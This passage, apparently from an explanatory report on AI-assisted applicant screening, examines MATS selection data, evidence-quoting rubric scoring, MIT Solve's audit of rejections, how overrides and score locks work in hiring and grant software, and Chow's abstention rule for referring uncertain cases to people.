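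A fairer comparison is with all the empirical applicants at the third stage, of whom groups ranked 19%. The figure for the coding-test applicants is higher, at 36%, but there were only 14 of them, so the 95% range is wide, from 16% to 61%. If their real chance of being ranked had been 19%, 14 applicants would still do at least this well about one time in ten. Groups also followed up seven of the 14 with a test, interview or other step, the same rate as for everyone else. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the coding result to the score barely improved the prediction of who got ranked, raising the AUC from 0.68 to 0.69.

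The recommendation route added no new evidence. The language model read each application with one group's work in mind, and 118 people advanced because its recommendation was strong enough to outweigh their general score. Groups ranked 13 of them, a lower rate than for the third stage as a whole, but without this route the groups would not have seen any of the 13. A second automated reading of the same file can therefore help some applicants reach the groups, but the groups have to review about nine such applications for each one they rank.

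The third route was the only one that rested on a person's judgement. Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees had applied through the regular process, of whom nine had passing scores and 14 had failing scores. Groups ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, which is almost the same rate. Among people Nanda had chosen to train, passing on the score seems to have made no difference. Nanda had presumably seen them work, and an application can't contain that kind of evidence. However, MATS notes that the eight may have come through Nanda's own selection process, in which case one person's opinion counts both in choosing the trainees and in ranking them.

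### Rankings and later performance

A ranking shows that a group liked an applicant, and the group could be wrong. In May 2026 the summer fellows had just started, so MATS had no ratings of their work.

Results from earlier cohorts are discouraging. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used coding test results, education, listed skills and, where available, central review scores to predict how mentors later rated fellows. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. The coding test's weight in these predictions was small or negative. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the test predicted admission to all three cohorts fairly well, but that its correlation with mentors' ratings ranged from −0.18 to 0.02. MATS now recommends dropping the test or giving it less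 weight, but also credits the same kind of test with finding five good applicants.

The correlation is weaker evidence than MATS suggests, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Someone who got in with a poor coding result usually had another strength to make up for it, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill.

The same problem affects the one outside check on the summer 2026 score. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a group that sets applicants a five-hour engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between task results and MATS scores among the 87 applicants who completed the task (95% range −0.17 to 0.26). These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so their scores were too similar for the comparison to reveal much.

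MATS has compared automated and human review against fellows' later performance once. It applied the simplest part of the new method, counting skills at each of the three levels, to the applications of fellows from two earlier cohorts. The counts explained 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while the central review scores from the earlier process, which MATS describes as human-graded, explained 16% and 18%. The full rubric might have done better, but MATS hasn't run it on the old applications.

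### References and AI-written text

The worked example in the first section relied on referees to distinguish leaders from assistants. MATS collects up to two references per applicant and, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, sends referees a form with its own questions. This is real verification, though the applicant picks the referees.

But the groups read the references at the third stage, after the largest cut, which is based on the score. A referee who could confirm that an applicant led a project can't help if that applicant has already been rejected.

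MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* examines who the referees were, not what they wrote. Groups ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others. Much of this gap probably has nothing to do with the referee, because MATS collects references at the second stage and the others therefore include people who dropped out or failed before then. Among empirical applicants at the third stage, having such a referee was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a group ranked them (an AUC of 0.57).

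In the previous cohort, mentors rated fellows with an AI safety referee about a third of a point higher on a ten-point scale than other fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not help predict these ratings once the central review scores were known. A referee's employer mostly shows whether the applicant is already in the field. Nobody has yet tested whether the referees' answers would have improved the selection.

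MATS also ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check. On the question most people answered, groups ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants with flagged text and 9.7% of the 1,546 whose text looked human. As with the essays at the public policy school, reviewers may have penalised the style, or the applicants who used AI may have been weaker. MATS can't tell which, and it warns that Pangram may flag people who used ChatGPT or Grammarly only to edit answers they wrote themselves.

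Many research groups used an optional test of research judgement, which 393 empirical applicants took. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 24 of these applicants are labelled "Cheated" for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64 points, the same as applicants in the top band, but groups ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top band. The groups seem to have discounted a high score when they had a reason to distrust it, although they relied on the label being correct.

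The site recommended making the policy on AI use more explicit. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS bans applicants from using language models in any part of the application unless a test or form allows it. MATS monitors for their use and may disqualify people who break the rule.

An interview gives a human reviewer another chance to check whether applicants understand what they submitted. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort describes a 25-minute interview that included a presentation on an assigned paper. The interviewer also brought up one of the applicant's essays, which caught the applicant somewhat off guard. The applicant, who had a poor coding result and was rejected by eight of the nine groups they applied to, believes the essay won them the interview. This is one person's guess, but it fits the evidence that groups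 look for different things.

### Scores with cited evidence

A MATS score of 2.63 doesn't show a reviewer which sentence in the application produced it. Purdue's summer research programme required its model to provide excerpts from the application, which solves this problem. It also asked the model for positive and negative points.

The quotations save the coordinator much time. The statements ran from about 500 to 2,000 words. If the average was 1,000, a coordinator reading 250 words a minute would need 80 hours to read all 1,200 statements. With a quotation, the coordinator only has to check whether the applicant wrote the sentence and whether it meets the description for that score. Software could do the first check by searching the statement for the exact words. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the model scored everyone in 4.6 hours for $25, and the coordinator then spent four hours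 on review. In earlier years, staff had spent weeks recruiting and training human graders and reconciling their scores.

The staff also had to rewrite the rubric. The old one, written for human graders, rewarded "contagious enthusiasm", which no single sentence in an application can show. The new one rewards things a reader can find in the application, such as applying for opportunities through a competitive process. As a result, the model scored more consistently, and the coordinator found its scores easier to check.

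The old rubric, however, allowed for where a student studied. At a small liberal arts college, a self-driven project with one professor could earn full marks for initiative. The new rubric requires students to seek opportunities outside their home institution for full marks, so a student can no longer earn them by making the most of a college with few laboratories, even though a reader who knew the college might be impressed. Some of the new criteria are also easy to satisfy. Naming a department or professor at Purdue helps an applicant's score, and a chatbot can supply a name in seconds.

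Quotations work much better for checking high scores than low ones. If the model gives three points for initiative, one quoted sentence can justify the score. If it gives zero because it found no initiative, there is nothing to quote, and the coordinator has to read the whole statement to find out whether the model missed something. The coordinator also reviewed applicants from highest total score to lowest, so a wrongly low score moved an applicant further down the list.

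The low scores were also less reliable. Aggarwal and colleagues scored every statement with three OpenAI models and compared the totals, which could reach 18. The average gap between the highest and lowest totals was about two points or less for applicants to whom GPT-5.2 gave 13 or more, but four points or more for those it scored below 10. Some of this disagreement comes from the two weaker models, which the researchers considered too lenient or too shallow. But they did not formally compare the models' scores with human scores, so nobody knows how often GPT-5.2 was too harsh.

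The quoted sentence can still be false, and somebody has to contact the laboratory it mentions to find out. But quotations could reduce the work of checking, because they show which few claims a high score depends on. A programme could check only those claims, and only for shortlisted applicants.

### MIT Solve's check of its rejections

MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose, went back to applications its software had rejected, a check that was not possible with the MATS table. Its screening tool, built with two business schools, estimates the probability that a project will pass the first round and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide the "To Review" cases themselves.

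In MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, staff audited 80 projects that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the other ten, the tool had passed a project that staff would have failed. These errors took up some of the reviewers' time, but a person still read these projects at the next stage.

The other two looked like wrongful rejections. Staff reviewed one again and decided that the tool had correctly rejected an application their colleagues should not have passed. The second was an error by the tool, though reviewers thought the project would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

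One confirmed wrongful rejection in 80 projects may make the tool look more accurate than it is, because only the projects it failed could have been wrongly rejected, and MIT Solve doesn't give their number. If there were 40, the rate in the sample was 2.5%, and the true rate could be as high as 13%. MIT Solve also doesn't specify whether the staff made their decisions without knowing the tool's, which would make the result stronger.

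MIT Solve is considering stricter thresholds that would let the tool reject more projects without a human reading them. It is considering this because staff turned down 59% to 73% of the "To Review" projects, depending on the category, and only 3% of these projects reached the semifinals. But staff advanced the other 27% to 41%, so a stricter threshold could cause more wrongful rejections than the audit found.

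The tool was much worse at giving reasons than at making decisions. When the tool and the staff had both rejected a project, staff found at least one of the tool's listed reasons wrong 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. Overturning every rejection that came with a bad reason would have reversed many decisions the staff thought were correct. MIT Solve has decided not to send the explanations to applicants yet.

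## How overrides, score locks and corrections work

A reviewer who learns that a score is wrong needs a way to change it. Screening products differ in which part of the record a reviewer can change and in what happens to that change when the software rescores the applicant.

Suppose a fellowship programme's software scores applicants from 1 to 5 for research, technical skill and writing, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One applicant, who wrote "I led the project", gets 5, 4 and 4. The total is 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.5, above the cutoff of 3.5. A reviewer calls a referee, who explains that the applicant joined the project late and ran a few of the analyses. The reviewer lowers the research score to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The total becomes 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.0, so the applicant no longer advances.

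The reviewer has overridden one score, and the effect on the total depends on that score's weight. Each research point adds half a point to the total, so if a reviewer had given a minor role a 3, the applicant would have been exactly on the cutoff. Lowering the technical skill or writing score alone could not have changed the result, because even a 1 for technical skill leaves a total of 3.6.

### Overriding part of a score

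Maki sells software that scores job candidates' assessments and screening interviews, and its override works much like this one. Penda explains in *Overriding an AI-generated score* that a recruiter opens one of the scored skills, enters a new score from 0 to 100 and must give a reason. Maki then recalculates the overall score. The original AI score stays visible beside the new one, with the reason and the name of the person who changed it, and a history records any later changes. Every user except those with the "Interviewer" role can override a skill score, but nobody can edit the overall score directly.

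This restriction forces the reviewer to show where the score went wrong. If the fellowship reviewer could type 3.0 as the total, a colleague would not know whether the objection was to the research or the writing. However, a reviewer who has already decided to reject someone can still choose a research score low enough to do so. Some facts also fit none of the dimensions. If an applicant invented a referee, the reviewer may have to record the dishonesty by lowering a score for research or writing.

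Journeyfront's *Introducing AI Resume Review* announces a product, still in beta, that could run the fellowship example almost exactly. The employer gives each attribute a weight from 1 to 10, so weights of 5, 3 and 2 would work. The software highlights the résumé phrases behind each score. When a recruiter edits a score, the software recalculates the overall score and records which scores came from a person.

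Canditech, which sells job tests, also lets employers write their own pass-or-fail rules for the AI to apply. A reviewer who disagrees with the result for one rule clicks a thumbs-down icon, according to Rosenblat's *How Do You Review AI Auto-Scoring Results in Canditech?* This turns a fail into a pass, or the reverse, and recalculates the weighted total. A thumbs-up restores the AI's result. For answers that the AI rates with stars, the reviewer changes the number of stars. Each star above the first is worth a quarter of the question's points, so raising a 20-point answer from three stars to four adds 5 points. A pass-or-fail result is quick to reverse but doesn't allow partial credit. If the rule were "has led a research project", the reviewer would have to either pass or fail someone who had led half of one.

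Reviewers also have to notice which results need reversing, and they have little reason to check a result marked as a pass. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight language models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs. They removed required qualifications from some of the résumés and asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The weakest model detected 26% of the removals and the strongest detected 87%. A reviewer who checked only the weakest model's fails would have overlooked most of the removals.

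### The override in USA Staffing

USA Staffing, the hiring software that OPM runs for federal agencies, lets HR staff override an applicant's overall results. OPM's *Rating Details Overview* describes a window where staff use one drop-down menu to change whether the applicant meets the minimum qualifications and another to change the final rating. After an override, an icon marks the applicant's record, and one button removes all of that applicant's overrides.

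HR staff can also use overrides to record experts' opinions. Under OPM's instructions, once a panel has reviewed the applicants, staff open its recommendations next to the existing ratings, choose a new rating and select "Override Applicant Score". The new rating can reflect any fact, including one that no test measured. But the icon shows only that someone changed the rating, so later readers need a written reason to learn what the panel knew.

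Agency staff cannot change an applicant's score on USA Hire, OPM's automated tests. OPM's *Chapter 9 Create and Issue Applicant Lists* allows them to override the minimum-qualifications rating instead, using a code for ineligible applicants. If they find that an applicant lacks the required experience, they can act on that and still leave the score as a record of how the applicant did on the test.

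OPM also lets agencies enter the result of an assessment done outside the system, such as an interview, as a separate "manual assessment" with its own score. Agencies have to add this step before they publish the job announcement, and should tell applicants about it. It suits evidence they plan to collect from everyone, while an override is better for a fact that turns up about one person.

### Locking a reviewer's score

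Product makers use "lock" for two different settings. One stops reviewers from changing scores they have already submitted, and the other stops the software from replacing a person's decision when it runs again.

Good Grants, which makes software for grant programmes, lets managers lock reviewers' scores. According to its *Lock/Unlock reviewer scores*, reviewers have five minutes to change a score after submitting it. After that, they can see the score but can't edit it unless a manager unlocks it. If a manager turns the lock on after scoring has begun, earlier scores stay editable until the manager recalculates the leaderboard, which starts the five-minute limit for those scores.

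Scores lock after five minutes, which is enough time to fix a typing mistake. The lock prevents a reviewer from raising a favourite's score after seeing the rankings, or from giving in to a more senior colleague at the committee meeting. But it also prevents a reviewer from acting on a referee's answer that arrives the next day. Managers can unlock only one entry at a time, so if a funder found that an attachment had been missing from forty applications, a manager would have to unlock each affected score separately.

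Other products put the lock at a different point or have none. If a programme lets applicants edit their applications after submitting them, ZoomGrants advises it to keep scoring locked until the deadline, so that reviewers don't score text that later changes. SAP's recruiting software let users change an interview rating even after the job had closed, which SAP described as a system limitation.

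### When the software runs again

Software may rescore an applicant for several reasons. Testlify, another maker of job tests, offers a button that makes the AI rescore all the relevant answers, for use when its scoring models have changed (Testlify's *How to Recalculate AI Scores for Candidates*). The hiring software described in Hireology's *AI Match* automatically starts a new run when a candidate updates a résumé or application.

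In the fellowship example, the application still contains "I led the project" and has no record of the telephone call, so a new run could give the applicant 5 for research again.

| Stage | Research | Technical skill | Writing | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Advances |
| Reviewer's override | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | Rejected |
| Second run, no lock | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Advances |
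| Second run, research score locked | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | Rejected |

Without a lock, the applicant advances on a claim that the reviewer has already found to be false. If résumé updates trigger new runs, an applicant could undo the override by correcting a spelling mistake, without knowing the override existed.

JobReady360, software that includes scoring for student applications, had a similar problem. According to the company's feedback board, *Student Applications*, users could edit an AI score like any other, but when they saved their changes, the AI scored the application again. The proposed fix was to credit anyone who changed a value as the scorer and to make AI rescoring a separate action that users could choose. The company has marked the request as completed. The proposal also called for new AI scores whenever someone changes a rubric item assigned to the AI, but it did not specify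 whether scores credited to a person would be exempt.

The instructions for Maki, Canditech and Testlify do not specify how rerunning the AI affects a score that a person has edited. A buyer could find out in a few minutes by editing a test candidate's score and running the AI again.

Among products for screening applicants, Oracle's PeopleSoft has the clearest protection against rescoring. Its screening awards points by fixed rules, without a language model. According to Oracle's *Running Screening Levels and Applying Results*, an employer can allow staff to change a pass to a fail, or the reverse, before applying the results. Once staff apply them, later runs skip those applications. This applies to every application with applied results, so it preserves software errors as well as human corrections. Applying the results can also send rejection letters, so the software may stop rescoring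 people at the same point that it rejects them. If an applicant submits a new application for the same job, PeopleSoft screens it from scratch.

In Moodle, a platform that schools and universities use to run courses, a teacher can override a grade in the gradebook. Moodle's test script for this feature has testers check that the grade can no longer be changed from the assignment. It can change again only after the teacher unticks the override. Lambda Solutions describes a gradebook that has both overrides and locks. An overridden grade ignores updates from elsewhere in the course, but a teacher can still edit it, while a locked grade cannot be edited by hand either. The fellowship programme would want an override, which stops the software from changing a score but still lets people correct it.

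Another solution is to keep human and AI scores separate. Ashby, which makes recruiting software, averages human reviewers' ratings independently of the AI's results, according to its *AI-Assisted Application Review*. Recruiters can rerun the AI evaluation on all active candidates without changing that average. But they can also sort candidates by the share of AI criteria met, and a recruiter who does this may never see a low human rating.

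A record of past runs helps less. SmartSimple's *AI Application Analysis Overview* describes grant software that processes each application from scratch on every run and keeps a history of its scores, with the time of the latest run. A reviewer could notice from the history that a total had jumped between runs, but the history would not prevent the jump.

There appears to be no published trial of either kind of lock. A programme could run one fairly easily by locking the scores in a random half of its applications, then having people judge the final decisions without knowing which applications had locked scores. Until someone does, the case for locks rests on examples like JobReady360's.

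### What a lock costs

A lock preserves wrong scores as well as right ones. In another request on JobReady360's board, a student had submitted an application without an essay, then resubmitted it with the essay a few days later. The AI gave the first version a low score, so the student needed it to score the application again. If a reviewer had already locked the score, the new essay would not have changed it.

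The same could happen in the fellowship example. Suppose the referee calls back a week later to say they had confused the applicant with another student, and that the applicant did lead the project. The research score should go back up. Without a lock, a new run would have restored it by luck, but with the lock it stays at 2 until a person changes it. So a lock needs an owner who receives new evidence about the applicant and can unlock the score.

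What the programme locks can also change the outcome. Suppose it later decides that research counted for too much, and changes the weights to 0.2 for research and 0.4 for each of the others. With research corrected to 2, the applicant's total is 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.6, which is above the cutoff. The applicant would advance if the programme had locked only the research score, but would stay rejected if it had locked the total at 3.0, because that total uses the old weights, which no longer apply to anyone else.

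Planview's software for scoring business projects has this second kind of lock. *Locking project scores* explains that new criteria and weights do not apply to a project while its scoring is locked. When someone unlocks it, the project takes on the current criteria and its scores may change. Locking the whole score therefore postpones a rule change, and someone who unlocks it to fix one score may find that several have changed. Lambda Solutions warns of a related problem in gradebooks, where once someone overrides a calculated total, it no longer updates when the grades used to calculate it change.

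### Correcting the evidence behind a score

A reviewer can sometimes avoid the conflict with later runs by correcting the evidence as well as the score. If the programme adds the referee's answer to the model's input, the next run may lower the research score without a lock. But the model may give more weight to the applicant's longer, more detailed account, so the reviewer would still need to check the new score. 100Hires, another recruiting product, works partly like this. Its AI scores can change when new evaluation answers are added to a candidate's record, and the company suggests scoring again after an interview only when the notes add important evidence.

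In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) built a system for grant reviewers around corrections of this kind. They divided a foundation's rubric into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 small checks, such as whether a project's budget fits its planned activities. For each check, a language model records the evidence, a score and a recommendation. The score for a criterion is the weighted average of its subcriterion scores: Σwx / Σw, where x is a score and w its weight.

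An expert can correct the cited evidence, reject a claim, change a score or delete a recommendation without rewriting the rest of the review. If the model overlooked an attachment, Varapaev and colleagues suggest adding it and refreshing only the affected record. The new run then makes the correction instead of undoing it.

Varapaev and colleagues tested the system on 35 applications from nonprofit organisations. Its total scores averaged 0.57 points higher on a five-point scale than those in 105 reviews from the original competition. Agreement with those reviews was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The foundation's reviewers then reassessed the same applications with the system's drafts to hand, and agreement on individual criteria was 0.58. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is for whole applications and the second is for single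 criteria. The reviewers had also read the system's scores before entering their own and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have moved towards them.

A simpler system with one prompt per criterion scored 0.33 against the same assessments. That comparison is biased towards SAGE because the reviewers had seen SAGE's drafts but not the simpler system's.

The reviewers' comments give a better idea of how much there was to correct. The drafts contained 1,584 claims. In their comments, reviewers confirmed 51.2% of these, disputed 18.6% and did not address the rest. They disputed about eight claims per application, or 27% of the claims they addressed. These figures are approximate because a language model matched the claims to the comments.

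When the researchers read the disputed cases themselves, they found that the model had repeatedly used evidence that belonged to a different criterion, referred to documents that were not in the material it had read, misread figures in budgets, missed attachments, and given applicants too much credit for good intentions. A careful reader can find nearly all of these faults by checking the application, but cannot tell from it whether a partner organisation has really agreed to take part.

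Reviewers in the study entered scores and comments on the applications rather than editing the records, so the study did not measure how well or how quickly they edit them. Varapaev and colleagues recommend a trial in which some reviewers, chosen at random, get the system and others do not.

### Findings and exceptions

An override can change a result because the software got a fact wrong, or because someone has decided to make an exception. Suppose a job requires a degree. A recruiter who knows an applicant's overseas diploma may conclude that it is equivalent to one, which is a finding about the applicant. A manager may also waive the requirement for someone who has no degree. In software with pass-or-fail rules, both decisions would turn the same fail into a pass.

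Roy and colleagues argue that different people should be able to assess an applicant's evidence and waive a requirement. In their design, an ordinary recruiter can assess the evidence, while an HR administrator can also waive a requirement. The record keeps the original evidence, the assessment, any authorised exception and the final decision as separate entries, so a waiver can change the decision without changing the record of what the applicant has done.

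This would matter in the fellowship example if the programme director wanted to admit the applicant anyway, perhaps because of an excellent interview. An accurate record would show 2 for research, a total of 3.0 and an exception signed by the director. If the director raised the research score back to 5 to get the applicant over the cutoff, the record would again imply that the applicant had led the project. MATS's special routes avoided this problem by advancing people without changing their scores.

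Roy and colleagues also tested whether models would follow instructions about who may authorise an exception. When the prompt listed each user's permissions and marked the user's request, three of the four models carried out every authorised exception. The researchers still recommend that the surrounding software, not the model, confirm who the user is and enforce permissions for important actions. Even with these checks, an administrator with the right permission can waive a requirement for a bad reason. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether separate records help reviewers catch mistakes.

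### When to change the rule

Reviewers who keep making the same override may have found a fault in the rubric. Metaview, which sells AI screening software, advises recruiters to write one sentence per override on what the rating missed, then group matching reasons at the end of each week and take them to the hiring manager, who decides whether to change the criteria. If the manager approves a change, the software rates every application again.

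The company also suggests checking how applicants did at the next stage if a recruiter advanced them despite a low rating. This resembles Meehl's advice about experts' claimed exceptions, but it can't check the opposite kind of override, because applicants rejected despite a high rating never reach the next stage. To check those overrides, the employer would have to interview some of the rejected applicants anyway.

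The number of matching overrides means little without the number of similar applicants. If reviewers raised the scores of ten applicants with career breaks, and only twelve applicants had one, the rubric probably scores career breaks too low. If two hundred applicants had one and reviewers read all their applications, a new rule based on the ten would change 190 scores that the reviewers had left alone. The reasons for the overrides also need to match, because waivers and corrections of misread dates are not evidence for the same change.

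A rule change is most useful when the software already has the information but the rubric scores it wrongly. For example, if Purdue's coordinator kept raising the initiative scores of students who had created their own projects at small colleges, the programme should probably stop reserving full marks for students with opportunities outside their home institution. The relevant facts are in the statements, and a new rule would also help students whose statements the coordinator did not have time to reread.

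The fellowship applicant's case is different, because the decisive fact came from a telephone call. Suppose the programme reacted by giving everyone without a referee a 2 for research. Of 100 applicants who wrote "I led the project", 60 of them truthfully, 30 might have no referee because a supervisor had retired or not replied. If lacking a referee were unrelated to who led, 18 of the 30 would be telling the truth. If all 30 had the same scores as the original applicant, they would fall from 4.5 to 3.0, and the rule would reject 18 truthful applicants along with 12 others. It would also miss the applicant who prompted it, who did have a referee.

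The programme could instead ask every shortlisted applicant's referee what the applicant did on the project. This would also be a rule change, but it would change what evidence the programme collects without penalising anyone for a missing reply.

Benevity, which makes software for corporate grant programmes, lets administrators test draft criteria before adopting them. The tests run on applications that already have a final decision, and reviewers can't see the resulting scores (Benevity's *Managing AI scoring for grant applications*). When a programme adopts new criteria, existing scores stay tied to the version that produced them, so applicants in the same round may have scores from different rubrics. 100Hires advises employers to rescore everyone after a significant change, which makes the scores comparable. But in software without a score lock, rescoring could erase every override, so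 the programme would first need a list of its corrections and the reasons for them.

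## Sending uncertain cases to a person

An override only helps if a reviewer notices that a score is wrong, and a reviewer with 1,200 files cannot read most of them closely. Abstention lets the reviewer concentrate on fewer files. The software decides the cases for which it has enough evidence and sends the rest to a person, as MIT Solve's tool does with its "To Review" projects.

### Chow's rule

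C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, published the standard rule for abstention in 1970. The rule assigns a penalty to each mistake and each referral, and the software refers a case when the average penalty for deciding would be higher than the penalty for referring. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.1 for a referral. If the software has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for deciding is 1 − p, so it should decide only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

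If the software estimates a 25% chance that its decision about an applicant would be wrong, it refers the applicant to a person. If the estimated chance is only 3%, it makes the decision itself.

For a yes-or-no decision, the software advances applicants who are more than 90% likely to be suitable, rejects those who are less than 10% likely, and refers everyone in between to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software only has to determine which of these three ranges an applicant's probability falls in, not the exact probability.

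One kind of mistake can also be worse than the other. If a later interview would catch most unsuitable applicants, wrongly advancing someone might count as only 0.2, while wrongly rejecting someone still counts as 1. The software should then advance anyone with more than a 50% chance of being suitable, but still reject only those below 10%.

The rule assumes that the software's probabilities are the true ones, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. If the software is right about only 80% of the applicants for whom it gives 97% confidence, each of those decisions carries an average loss of 0.2. That is twice the loss from a referral, but the software will never refer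 those applicants.

The cost of a referral should also include the reviewer's mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, makes this point by treating human review as part of the system to be tested. Of the hundred applicants who wrote "I led the project", sixty were telling the truth. If the software assumes that they all led, each decision costs 0.4 on average. A reviewer with the same files and no other information will also be wrong at least 40% of the time, and the referral itself adds 0.1, so the total is at least 0.5. A reviewer who calls a referee and accepts the answer will be wrong about 14 of the hundred. Even if the call doubles the cost of the referral itself to 0.2, the total is 0.34, which is still less than the software's 0.4.

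### Two tests for interview answers

Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, proposes two tests for automated job interviews that do not use the software's confidence at all.

The first is evidence sufficiency. The software checks each answer against three criteria and labels the evidence for each as positive, negative or insufficient, with a quotation from the answer. A text search then confirms that the quotation appears in the answer. The software rejects an answer with confirmed negative evidence on any criterion, advances one with confirmed positive evidence on all three, and refers the rest to a person. For example, it rejects an engineer who describes skipping the tests, but refers one who forgets to mention testing.

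The second test is decision stability, which requires the same decision for three wordings of the same answer. If one wording gets a different result, the software refers all three. In an early round, for example, the software advanced one version of an answer about duplicate orders and rejected the other two. (A real candidate gives only one answer, so an employer would have to generate the other versions.)

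GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all 540 answers in the study, and no real candidates took part. The questions came from 60 scenarios in software engineering, customer support and operations. For each scenario, the model wrote a good answer, one that described bad practice and one that left out necessary information, each in three wordings. Models from the same family also produced most of the reference decisions that Alsayed used to judge the results, so an "error" usually means a disagreement with another AI's opinion.

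Alsayed developed the method on 108 answers, fixed the rules, and then ran a validation round and a final test on 216 answers each. The simplest of the four methods compared scores each criterion from 1 to 4. It advances answers that average at least 3, rejects those that average 1.5 or less, and refers those in between to a person.

| Method | Referred in validation | Errors among decisions | Referred in final test | Errors among decisions |
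|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 72 (33%) | 9 of 144 (6.3%) | 62 (29%) | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 18 (8%) | 26 of 198 (13.1%) | 16 (7%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Labels and quotation check | 24 (11%) | 26 of 192 (13.5%) | 21 (10%) | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| Full method, with stability test | 50 (23%) | 15 of 166 (9.0%) | 32 (15%) | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

All four methods can abstain, so the study has no error rate for software that must decide every case. The closest evidence is the effect of adding the stability test. It referred another 26 answers in validation, 11 of which the software had gotten wrong, and another 11 in the final test, only one of which the software had gotten wrong. The other ten came from five sets of three wordings in which the software had advanced two and referred the third.

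Chow's costs can be used to compare the methods, counting each error as 1 and each referral as 0.1. If reviewers got every referred case right, the scores-only method would total 9.2 in the final test (three errors and 62 referrals), and the full method would total 10.2. In validation the totals would be 16.2 and 20.0. The simplest method has the lowest total of the four both times, and in the final test the full method would not have the lowest total at any referral cost.

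Alsayed does not claim the full method is better, and acknowledges that the study has no expert judgements or evidence about performance at work. Alsayed also wrote the final test's scenarios after seeing the validation results, and did not study what happens to a case after referral.

The reference decisions also look doubtful. Only 72 of the 216 answers in the final test were meant to contain enough evidence to advance, but the reference decisions advanced 128, so at least 56 answers meant to be bad or incomplete passed. GPT-5.4-mini may have included information it was told to leave out. But if the reference decisions were too lenient, some of the decisions counted as correct are ones that an evidence test should prevent.

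### Confident mistakes

An applicant who lies fluently could pass both tests, because an invented project can supply a good quotation for every criterion and a false story will often get the same result in three different wordings. Chen and Xiao found that stability and accuracy are also separate qualities in résumé screening. Two simple word-matching methods changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions when the presentation changed, far less than the language models did, but the best language model was better at judging candidates.

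The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of job seekers who recorded interview answers. They embellished more when they knew AI would evaluate them. The AI scored embellishers as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked the embellishers down. This is some evidence that people can notice embellishment that software misses, though the university doesn't report how often the evaluators were right. When candidates were told what the AI would look for, they embellished no more than they did with human evaluators.

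Chow's rule does not solve this problem, because a convincing lie can make the software confident. The danger is greater if the software learned from past decisions. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes such a system at the University of Texas at Austin. It used 1,467 old applications to predict whom the computer science department would admit to its PhD programme. According to Inside Higher Ed, the system's makers said it was only meant to replicate what the committee was already doing.

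Suppose a committee admitted 95% of past applicants who gave a detailed account of leading a project, but only 60% of those accounts were true. A model trained on these decisions would correctly give the next such applicant a 95% chance of admission. Because 95% is above the 90% threshold, the software would admit the applicant without a referral. The model's estimate accurately reflects how likely the committee is to believe the account, which has only a 60% chance of being true.

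Training on later performance would help, but a programme only observes the performance of people it admitted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained this way learns how applicants selected by a person perform, which may not hold for everyone else.

The largest gaps between GRADE's scores and the reviewers' were also for applicants GRADE rated very low. It gave some of them between 1 and 2 out of 5, while the reviewers gave them between 2 and 4. Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that the reviewers had information the model lacked, such as publications. The committee rejected many of these applicants anyway, but nobody would have looked at their files if GRADE had referred only the borderline cases.

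### Requiring outside evidence

An abstention rule can also require evidence from outside the application. A programme could require a university record for a degree, a test for a programming skill and a referee's answer for a claim to have led a project. The software would have to abstain until that evidence arrived, however convincing the application was.

The quotation check in Alsayed's method searches only the candidate's own answer, and just six of the 648 assessments in the final test failed it. The method could instead require a quotation from a referee's form.

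One referee might not be enough. In the worked example, when a referee confirms that an applicant led, the chance that this is true rises to 87%, still below the 90% threshold. The programme could then ask a second referee who is equally reliable and answers independently.

| Referees' answers | Applicants | Chance of having led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confirm | 50 | 97% | Software accepts the claim |
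| One confirms | 24 | 46% | Software refers the case |
| Neither confirms | 26 | 2% | Software rejects the claim |

The software could now decide roughly 76 of the hundred cases, with about two mistakes. The second answer would add less information if both referees were the applicant's friends, because their kindness would no longer be independent.

Some truthful applicants will have no referee who replies. Under this rule, the software sends their applications to a reviewer instead of lowering their scores, and the reviewer can look for other evidence, such as the project's records or another colleague's account.

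### The reviewers' workload

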